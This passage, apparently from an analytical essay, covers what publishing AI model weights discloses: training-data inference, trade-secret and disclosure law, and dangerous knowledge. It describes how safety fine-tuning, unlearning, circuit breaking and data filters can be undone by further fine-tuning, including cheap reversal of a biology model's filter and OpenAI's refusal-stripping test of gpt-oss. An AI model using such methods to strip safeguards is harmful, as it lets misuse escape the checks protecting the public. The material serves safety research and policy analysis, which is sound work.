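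The second way uses the fact that many developers publish a model both before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved them. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, took a collection of public documents and estimated how training on each one would move the original weights. A program then picked documents whose combined movement pointed the same way as the real one. If θ<sub>0</sub> and θ<sub>f</sub> are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and *g*(*x*) is the movement that document *x* would cause, the program looked for the set *B* with the largest value of

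Σ<sub>*x* ∈ *B*</sub> *g*(*x*) · (θ<sub>f</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>).

Each term is large when a document pushes the weights strongly in the right direction. Taking the documents with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, probably because those documents were too similar. The program therefore added documents one at a time, taking into account those it had already selected.

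In the main tests, the method picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages out of 10,000. The researchers labeled them with the fine-tuned model, then trained a new model on the labeled passages.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 66 percent correct | 80 percent | 88 percent |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes | 40 percent | 60 percent | 88 percent |
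| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55 percent | 64 percent | 81 percent |

In another test, a Llama model was tested on predicting ordinary web text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 3.3 when trained on random documents, 2.3 when trained on selected ones, and 2.0 when trained on the real data.

These documents were substitutes for the training data rather than copies, and in the web text test they resembled it barely more than random documents did. The method can only choose from documents the searcher already has, so it couldn't produce the coatings firm's recipe for someone who doesn't have it. But when Morris and colleagues mixed some of the real training data into the public collection, the results improved as the share of real data grew, and they think an attacker might be able to identify that data.

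### Clues in the tokenizer

Even the list of tokens used to split up text contains information about a developer's choices. A program usually builds the list by starting with single bytes and repeatedly joining the neighbouring pair that is most common in a large sample of text, so the order of the joins depends on what was in the sample. In GPT-4o's list, the 52nd join combined a semicolon with a line break, a pairing typical of computer code.

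Suppose, with invented figures, that a semicolon followed by a line break makes up 20 in every 1,000 pairs in code and none in English prose, while "t" followed by "h" makes up 5 in code and 30 in prose. If the program that built the tokenizer joined the semicolon and line break first, the share of code, *a*, must satisfy 20*a* ≥ 5*a* + 30(1 − *a*), so at least two thirds of the sample was code. Every later join gives another inequality. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the mixture that best fits thousands of these inequalities, which takes at most about a day for a commercial tokenizer. In tests on tokenizers the researchers had built themselves, its errors were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times smaller than those of simpler methods.

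"Data Mixture Inference: What do BPE Tokenizers Reveal about their Training Data?" estimated that the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63 percent code and that the text used for GPT-4o's was 39 percent non-English. It also found that Meta had copied the first 100,000 merge rules in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added its own mainly to handle more languages. These figures are only a guide to a model's training data, because a developer may train the tokenizer on a different mix of text than the model. This kind of disclosure also isn't specific to releasing weights, since companies with hosted models often publish their tokenizers so that customers can estimate their bills.

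Released weights can also reveal something about the data behind a developer's closed models. Every token has its own row of numbers in the model, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 blog post, describes a search through these rows in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Some of the largest rows belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI keeps private, uses the same tokens, so the blogger asked it to translate the phrases. It translated some correctly and failed on others. Because each phrase is a single token, GPT-5 couldn't work out the meaning from the characters and must have learned the phrases it got right in training.

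One reader objected that the size of a row depends on several things besides the training data. The translations are better evidence, though they don't reveal which websites OpenAI collected or how much it took from them.

### What a developer can still keep secret

A developer can't keep a model's architecture secret after releasing the weights, because nobody can run them without knowing how the layers fit together. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has a section on the architecture. OpenAI gives far less detail about the training data. Its *gpt-oss*, a page of safety documentation, mentions trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and filters that removed hazardous material about biology. A competitor can't tell from this description which documents the filters removed.

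The full training collection also stays mostly secret, because the weights are too small to hold it all. Failed experiments are even safer, because the published weights carry no trace of them. A developer may have trained fifty small models to find the best balance of code and prose, then rejected forty-nine. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act recognizes that expensive research proving that a process won't work can be a trade secret.

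A release therefore narrows the developer's trade secret claim but doesn't end it. Under the approach in *Trandes*, the subway surveying case, a developer could publish weights and keep its data secret. But it can't keep claiming all its "training data" as a single secret when anyone can use its tokenizer to estimate, within a day, how much of the tokenizer's training data was code. It has to identify something the published files don't reveal, such as which archive it licensed or how it scored documents for quality.

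### Secret data and laws that demand a summary

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets (*Civil Code section 3111*, Public.Law). The law covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, whether free or paid. It has no general exemption for open weights, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they include personal information, and how the developer cleaned them. A company that substantially modifies another developer's model and releases the result must also publish a summary.

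The legislature seems to have had trade secrets in mind. The Californian law firm ECJ says an earlier draft would have required developers to describe each dataset, which might have let competitors work out exactly what a developer used. The resulting summaries are vague, and according to Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named any specific dataset.

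Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argued, among other things, that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets.

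On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading" (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Trandes had lost its claim to its engineering formulas for much the same reason.

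xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. By 28 November it had not ruled, so developers still have to comply. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI, while California replied that the company still hadn't identified a secret it would have to publish. One of the judges pressed the state's lawyer on where its power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief on the other side, which argues that the public needs this information and that the law doesn't seem to burden xAI unduly.

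If xAI identifies a secret, it will have to deal with *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency research on its pesticides before it could sell them, and Congress later let the agency publish much of this research and rely on it when considering competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government may owe compensation for taking them. But Monsanto could rely on this only for research it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the statute promised secrecy, because after 1978 it submitted data knowing the new terms.

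A developer that releases a model in California today also knows the terms, but one that released a model in 2023 didn't. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) suggests that applying the law to older models may strengthen the claim for compensation. A developer that knew the terms may still have a claim. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand, even though the companies could have avoided disclosure by not selling cigarettes there.

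The European Union's AI Act also requires a public summary of training data. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office would begin enforcing this duty on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests three weeks after enforcement began. The Act exempts some open-source developers from other paperwork but not from this summary.

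The Commission's July 2025 template requires more detail than the Californian summaries have so far provided. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Small companies may list fewer. For material licensed from copyright owners, developers need only disclose that they have such licences and what kind of data the licences cover. The template therefore reveals the main public sources but lets developers keep secret how they selected, filtered and combined them.

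Neither summary would help the coatings firm much. If its page came from a supplier's small website, the domain probably wouldn't be in the European list, and the developer might disclose only that it used public web pages in a Californian summary.

### When publishing weights wrongfully discloses somebody else's secret

Under US trade secret law, a developer isn't liable merely because its model reveals someone else's secret. Liability depends on how the developer obtained the text containing the secret and what it knew when it published the weights.

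If the developer broke into the firm's server, it acquired the page by improper means and can't publish it. If it bought the page from a former employee, the firm has to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, that the employee had stolen it or owed the firm a duty to keep it secret. A developer that got the page by accident could argue in its defense that it had spent millions on training, and so materially changed its position, before anyone warned it. That defense would be harder to make if the warning came before training.

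Courts haven't settled what a developer has "reason to know" about a page that none of its staff has read. The firm that owns the secret could argue that the page was marked "confidential" and that a simple program would have caught the word. The developer could answer that the word also appears in millions of harmless emails and in published court judgments, so dropping every such page would remove little that was secret. That answer would be weaker if the page came from a site known for posting stolen files, or if the developer's crawler had bypassed a login. Bulk scraping may also be improper in itself, as the insurance quotes case suggests, but that case involved a competitor that targeted one company's database.

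A letter naming the file and its source would give the developer actual knowledge. If the weights are still private, the developer can retrain without that file or at least test whether the model reproduces it. If it ignores the letter and publishes a model that readily gives out the recipe in the file, the disclosure looks much more deliberate. A letter that arrives after the release could still make the developer liable for continuing to offer the weights, though it can argue that by then there was little left to disclose.

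Suppose instead that the firm gave the developer 300 recipes under a non-disclosure agreement to build an assistant for the firm's chemists. The developer then publishes the fine-tuned weights. It can't say it didn't know the recipes were confidential. Breach of contract doesn't normally require bad intent, so the developer could be liable even if an employee uploaded the weights by mistake.

Whether releasing the weights breaches a confidentiality agreement depends on the agreement's wording. Many agreements only forbid the recipient to disclose confidential information, so the parties would have to argue about whether anyone can extract the recipes from the weights. An agreement that also covers anything "derived from" the information would probably cover the weights themselves. The firm could then prove a breach without extracting any recipes, though it might recover little money if nobody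 else can extract them either. An agreement that allows use only for the firm's own project may be even easier to enforce, because the developer breached it as soon as it used the recipes to improve a product for everyone.

Some agreements have a "residuals" clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember afterwards. A developer might argue that this covers what its model has memorized. That argument looks weak, because these clauses usually refer to the unaided memory of people who had access to the information, but a firm that shares its recipes with an AI company would be safer if the agreement explicitly ruled it out.

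### How the firm could prove its case

The firm should download the weights and test them on its own computers. If it types half the recipe into a hosted chatbot, it may disclose the secret to the company it suspects. It should use prompts that its competitors could also write, and compare the results with those for similar recipes that never leaked.

A harmless made-up detail in the page would be much more persuasive evidence than matching figures, which the developer could attribute to published chemistry. The firm could put a different detail in each confidential copy, such as a false batch number, just as mapmakers used to add nonexistent streets to catch anyone who copied their maps. If the model reproduces the number from one supplier's copy, the firm has good evidence that the page came from that copy. However, the firm has to add the numbers before the leak, and a model may learn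 the recipe without learning the batch number.

The developer's records would show whether and when it collected the page, who supplied it and whether anybody had raised concerns. To see them, the coatings firm generally has to file a lawsuit detailed enough to survive an early motion to dismiss. xAI failed to do this when it accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the judge wouldn't treat asking a new employee about past work as encouraging theft. Extracted text would give the coatings firm stronger initial evidence that the developer had the page, but it wouldn't show what the developer knew.

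The firm should ask the court to seal its evidence, because every competitor could learn how to get the recipe from a public filing that included a prompt and the model's reply. Under federal law, the firm has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. No court has decided how often reasonable diligence requires a paint company to check new AI models for its recipes.

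### What posting online does to a secret

The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that the owner of a trade secret loses the property right by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. In the early years of the web, courts had to decide what happens when someone else discloses it.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma* (1995), the Church of Scientology sued Arnaldo Lerma, a former member, for posting texts online that it regarded as trade secrets. The texts came from a California court file that had been open to the public for 28 months. The Church also sued the *Washington Post*, which had got the texts from the same file and quoted from them. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled for the *Post*. She wrote that a secret posted on the internet is "effectively part of the public domain, impossible to retrieve". In her view, the person who first posts it may be liable,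 but someone who merely downloads it isn't.

A Californian judge, Ronald Whyte, was less comfortable with that result in a related case the same year, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*. He worried that an anonymous or penniless poster could destroy a valuable secret and leave the owner with nobody to sue. He wouldn't let a defendant argue that his own wrongful postings had ended the texts' secrecy, but he did count postings by other people. On that approach, a developer that wrongfully published the recipe couldn't defend itself by citing its own release, but a rival that later got the recipe from the weights might well be able to cite that release.

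*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) gives the most useful test for model weights. The association licensed the encryption system that stopped people from copying DVDs. In 1999 DeCSS, a program that defeated the encryption, appeared on the internet, and Andrew Bunner was one of many people who reposted it. A trial court ordered him to take it down. The California Court of Appeal eventually reversed that order because the program had already spread so widely that the encryption system was probably no longer secret.

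The appeal court added that a posting doesn't necessarily destroy a secret if the posting is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that the relevant people, such as competitors, don't learn of it. The federal Fourth Circuit similarly held in *Hoechst Diafoil v. Nan Ya Plastics* (1999) that a confidential document didn't automatically lose its secrecy when it ended up in a public court file by mistake.

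A single page can stay obscure even when the model containing it is on a public website. The *Bunner* test, when applied to weights, should depend on whether people in the coatings trade learn the recipe, not on how many people have the file. The recipe might stay secret after three million downloads if none of the downloaders can extract it. But if one engineer extracts it and posts it on a coatings forum under the name of the paint, it may stop being secret within days. If a moderator removes the post within an hour, it might do no lasting harm, so the firm should watch for such posts and act quickly.

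Brinkema's rule is too broad for model weights. Anyone who opened the texts Lerma posted could read them, so posting them was practically the same as disclosing them. Releasing weights may not disclose the training data until years later, if ever.

### Why deletion orders come too late

A court can order a developer to stop offering the weights, delete its own copies and train a new model without the page. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a similar requirement in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Such an order can work when the company holds the only copies.

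After an open release, thousands of people may have the model, and some will have fine-tuned it, compressed it or merged it with other models. A US injunction binds the defendant, its staff and people who knowingly act together with them, so it generally doesn't reach a student in another country who downloaded the model last year. A firm whose secret recipe is in the model could sue the people it can identify, but each of them could say they didn't know the recipe was there. Even if the developer managed to remove the recipe, nobody would have to install the corrected version.

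A firm that wants to stop further copies can ask the websites distributing its model to take it down, and they may agree, but American law gives the firm limited means to make them. Federal law shields websites from many claims over what their users upload, with an exception for intellectual property. But when Congress created the federal trade secret claim in 2016, it provided that the claim doesn't count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other federal statutes. A Massachusetts federal court relied on that provision in 2018 to dismiss a trade secret claim against the review site Glassdoor.

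European courts can order the recall or destruction of "infringing goods", which the trade secrets directive defines as goods that significantly benefit from a misused secret. A court would have much better grounds for ordering the destruction of an adapter fine-tuned on 300 of the firm's recipes, which clearly benefits from them, than of a general model trained only once on the firm's page, which hardly benefits from it. Such an order wouldn't recover the copies that strangers have already made.

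Money is the more realistic remedy once the recipe is generally known. American courts can base damages on the firm's losses, the developer's gains, or a reasonable royalty, and they can add a penalty if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. In *University Computing v. Lykes-Youngstown* (1974), the Fifth Circuit recognized that the value of the secret may be the right measure when a defendant has destroyed the secret by publishing it. A small developer that gave its model away may not be able to pay that much.

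A court order can still help before the recipe becomes public. If the model is hard to search, taking down the official copy reduces the number of people who might try, and a court can forbid a rival who already knows the recipe from using it. The firm's best chance is to stop the release, but it can ask a court to do that only if it learns in time that its page was in the training data.

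## Dangerous knowledge: when a model can teach what its training texts said

Suppose the coatings firm's page also warns that a certain mistake with the hardener fills the room with poisonous gas. The firm mainly wants to keep the silane figure from competitors, but everyone else has more reason to worry about the warning, because somebody could make the mistake on purpose. That person could learn as much from a model's correct paraphrase as from the firm's exact words, and could also ask the model follow-up questions.

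Extraction tests check only wording, so researchers test for knowledge by asking questions and marking the answers. The scores can be misleading. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For one version of the test, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Like a matched comparison for memorized passages, this keeps a model from getting credit for a good guess.

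### Facts that no single text states

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training texts state. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data that only implied a fact, then asked them for it directly. In one of the five tasks, the examples gave distances between well-known cities and a place identified only by a number. The model identified the place as Paris and could answer other questions about it without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even where putting the examples in a prompt didn't. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

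Researchers have since found more examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could then describe the code it wrote as insecure. Another model, trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds, began to act as if it were from the nineteenth century in other contexts too. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models can also use facts from earlier in their training to explain examples they are given later.

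A developer that deletes the only document stating a dangerous fact may leave enough information in other documents for the model to work it out. No extraction test would find the fact, because no passage in the training data states it. The US government can address a similar problem by classifying a compilation of individually harmless items, though its officials have the advantage of being able to read the items.

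It is less clear how often this happens with dangerous knowledge. In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on many examples that all pointed to the same hidden fact, whereas the pieces of a laboratory procedure would be scattered among trillions of tokens about other things. Treutlein and colleagues left more realistic tests to later work. Experiments that remove a whole subject from the training data provide some evidence, because they show whether a model can reconstruct it from the remaining data.

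### Keeping a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered data. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. For the final stage, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which put back the ones that weren't about the dangerous subject. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

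The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on tests of unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. So models of this size apparently didn't reconstruct the missing knowledge from the other 92 percent of the documents, though a larger model might.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on up to 305 million tokens of related text, in 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training, though O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many.

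*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50 in computing. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which may be harder to get. The question set's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their questions and the accompanying documents, and those documents were only a mild substitute for dangerous ones.

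Someone who fine-tunes a filtered model in this way already has the missing texts and is teaching them to the model, not extracting them from it. The release gives them a capable model to train, which may make the texts much easier to use, but it doesn't disclose what the texts say.

A filtered model can also use information that it didn't learn in training if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself, though the researchers note that a person with the same search engine could too.

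Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a subject. Models with this safeguard did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering worked better against several attacks than using either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the information.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can learn a habit like rudeness from text almost anywhere in the training data. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers still haven't established which training content leads to which capabilities. Until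 they do, a developer can't be sure it has removed the right documents.

Newer methods may last longer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) reports training a model on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text as one protected by filtering alone. If the same held for dangerous subjects, an attacker would need a much larger collection of text, which could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. But the result comes from small models, and the ratio may not be the same for models a hundred times larger.

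A developer could also keep two versions, publishing the filtered weights and keeping the full model on its own servers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, propose a similar arrangement for companies with hosted models, which would give the public a filtered version and reserve the full one for trusted users.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

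Filtering the training data doesn't help once a model has been trained. Developers would like to remove knowledge from the trained model instead, which is called unlearning. Most methods adjust the weights until the model stops giving correct answers about a subject, but the weights may still contain the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a better test. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and asked about the others, which nobody could have guessed from the retaught ones. A model that had lost the knowledge should still have failed. Instead, for every method they tested, the models recovered at least 88 percent of their original accuracy on facts learned in the main stage of training, provided the unlearning had left their other abilities intact.

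In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues continued training both the filtered models and the circuit-breaking models on ordinary text unrelated to the dangerous subject. The circuit-breaking models quickly began answering the biology questions again, while the filtered models didn't improve. The extra text was the same, so the answers must have come from knowledge that circuit breaking had left in the weights. A company could accidentally undo such a safeguard while adapting a model for customer service.

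A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), conjectures that this happens because existing methods suppress the sensitive output while the model's internal states still carry the knowledge. *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes methods that change the weights for relying on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to measure the knowledge it retains.

Unlearning therefore makes the knowledge harder to recover, but releasing the weights still discloses it. Anyone could get the knowledge with ordinary prompts before unlearning, while getting it afterwards may take someone who knows how to fine-tune a model. That may be enough protection for a hosted model, because the host can refuse to fine-tune it for suspicious customers. If the weights are published, however, one skilled person can undo the unlearning and post the result for everyone else.

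### Models of proteins and genomes

Protein models learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. They can predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights. Like developers of language models, some filter the training data, leaving out data on viruses to make misuse harder.

Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard on models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, training some on all the data and others without viral proteins. The filter had more effect on larger models, and almost all of that effect was on viral proteins. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 99 percent as much for other proteins.

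Excluding viral proteins from the training data didn't have a lasting effect, because fine-tuning on them restored the largest model's performance for less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. But most of the missing data is public, so an attacker wouldn't need to spend $200,000 creating it. The tests also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins in general, not how much it would help someone cause harm.

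When the researchers removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly at those families and didn't make up for the gap with what they had learned from the others. This is evidence that models, or at least this kind, can't easily infer what they weren't taught from related data.

The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that this filter may not have kept Evo 2 from learning some hazardous capabilities, which researchers could detect in the model's internal states. The paper also found that fine-tuning could undermine the filter in some circumstances.

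Undoing a data filter takes less and less expertise. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that one of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly reversed Evo 2's filter over a weekend for about $760, with the help of an AI coding agent. The model improved on the viruses it was fine-tuned on, but its improvement on a small set of other viruses wasn't statistically significant. The authors think the actual risk is low because other public models already do better on some of the relevant tasks.

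They conclude that policymakers should concentrate more on restricting access to dangerous new datasets. They estimate that AlphaFold 2, the model that made protein structures much easier to predict, probably cost about $1 million to train in 2021. The public data it relied on had cost about $12 billion to collect. If that ratio is typical, publishing a new dataset could disclose far more than publishing a model trained on old ones.

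### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

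The fine-tuned model almost never refused a dangerous request and lost none of its general ability. Its capabilities rose less dramatically than its refusal rate fell. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat the company's hosted model o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

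OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI says its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released.

This is a much better test than counting refusals. However, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with other companies' open models without fine-tuning those too, which probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

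However, when many developers use this method, it can miss gains that add up across releases. On the SecureBio tests, the fine-tuned model beat a DeepSeek model with web access by about 3 to 5 points. If ten releases in a row each beat the best existing open model by 3 points, no single release would look important, but the last would be 30 points above the original baseline.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the amount of text in several of its biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology. The models may have differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment. But the result is what one would expect if most important facts appear in many documents, because removing half the documents would leave most of the facts.

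### When the facts are already public

Every step of a dangerous procedure may already be in some published paper. Trade secret law treats public facts as already disclosed, but a combination of them can still be secret if it is hard to assemble. Safety researchers study the same problem by giving one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing how well the groups do. They call the difference uplift.

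The internet-only group's success rate in effect measures whether the knowledge was readily ascertainable before the model existed. A release adds little if most of that group succeed. If hardly any do, it is little comfort that all the facts are online somewhere, just as someone who stole a trade secret isn't excused because it could in theory have been pieced together from scattered publications.

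The comparison with trade secrets has limits. Once the coatings trade knows the recipe, further copies don't make it any less secret. But a clear new explanation of a dangerous procedure can still do harm after ten obscure ones, because somebody who couldn't follow the others may understand it. Trade secret law is also concerned with competitors, who already understand the subject, while the people who gain most from a clear explanation of something dangerous may be those who know least about it.

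The result also depends on what the other group is allowed to use. A released model may add a lot to a web search but very little to the open models that people have already downloaded. Comparing it with hosted models is harder, because their owners can block dangerous questions or close accounts.

### The case that releasing a model publishes the knowledge

On this view, a model that can teach a subject to anyone is a publication on that subject, whatever its weights look like. The best evidence comes from written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts without AI had taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

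The study was small, with ten people doing the written tasks and 47 doing the programming ones, and some had experience in testing AI models. But the models on their own often beat the novices using them, so the models contained knowledge that the novices failed to extract. Practice could narrow that gap without any change to the weights.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result from a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology experiment. Their odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. If 10 percent would succeed using the internet alone, for example, about 34 percent would succeed with AI.

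Most of this evidence concerns hosted models, but open models catch up. The UK AI Security Institute's report, which covers models up to October 2025, put them four to eight months behind. An open model may therefore be able to teach the same things within a year of a hosted model's release.

### The case that it adds little

The other side argues that the main obstacle is carrying out a procedure, not reading about it. Someone with perfect instructions may still contaminate the cells, order the wrong materials or give up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus.

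Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The models had no filters to block dangerous questions, so filtering can't explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

This trial is the best evidence that the models of mid-2025 added little in practice, but it is weaker evidence that they added nothing. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to a quarter or multiplying them by 2.6. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate was also uncertain.

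The trial also tested novices, so it can't tell us how much a trained biologist would gain from the same models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis for SecureBio and the research organization RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. This is a more serious problem for the reassuring reading, because the novices' lack of practical skill wasn't the only thing holding them back, and models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

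In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that inexperience offers much protection, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is the judgment of experienced scientists rather than the result of a trial, but many people already have basic laboratory skills and others can learn them.

The laboratory trial doesn't contradict the written tasks. The written tasks showed that people could clearly get knowledge from a model, while the trial tested whether they could then use it, and mostly they couldn't. The written tasks matter more for the narrower question of disclosure, because a release discloses what the model can correctly explain to people who couldn't otherwise have worked it out. How much danger that adds depends on what other obstacles those people face, and the laboratory evidence on that comes from models more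 than a year old.

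## Deciding whether to release: applying the test to one model

Suppose a developer has trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and wants to publish the weights. The training data includes:

- several hundred famous novels
- 1,000 pages of the coatings firm's confidential engineering manuals, which explain how to build and run its mixing plants
- a million questions with answers that the developer wrote for fine-tuning
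- 2,000 letters about patients from a European hospital
- biology papers, from which a filter removed the ones most useful for making weapons

A contractor left the manuals on an open server, and the model trained on each page once. The firm has found out and written to the developer. The hospital supplied its letters for a project on summarizing them, and an employee added them to the fine-tuning data, which the model trained on several times.

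| Data | Test | Likely recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | Copyright: whether the weights contain a copy | A skilled person starting from nothing, and for some books anyone |
| Manuals | Trade secrets: whether people in the trade could readily get the information | Someone who already has part of a page, or confirmation only |
| Questions and answers | Trade secrets, but the developer may give up its own | A skilled person starting from nothing |
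| Patient letters | Data protection and confidence: whether anyone has a realistic chance of learning about a patient | Someone who already has part of a letter |
| Biology papers | Safety: whether the model teaches dangerous things that people couldn't easily learn without it | Learned capability, which the four levels don't measure |

### The novels, the questions and the letters

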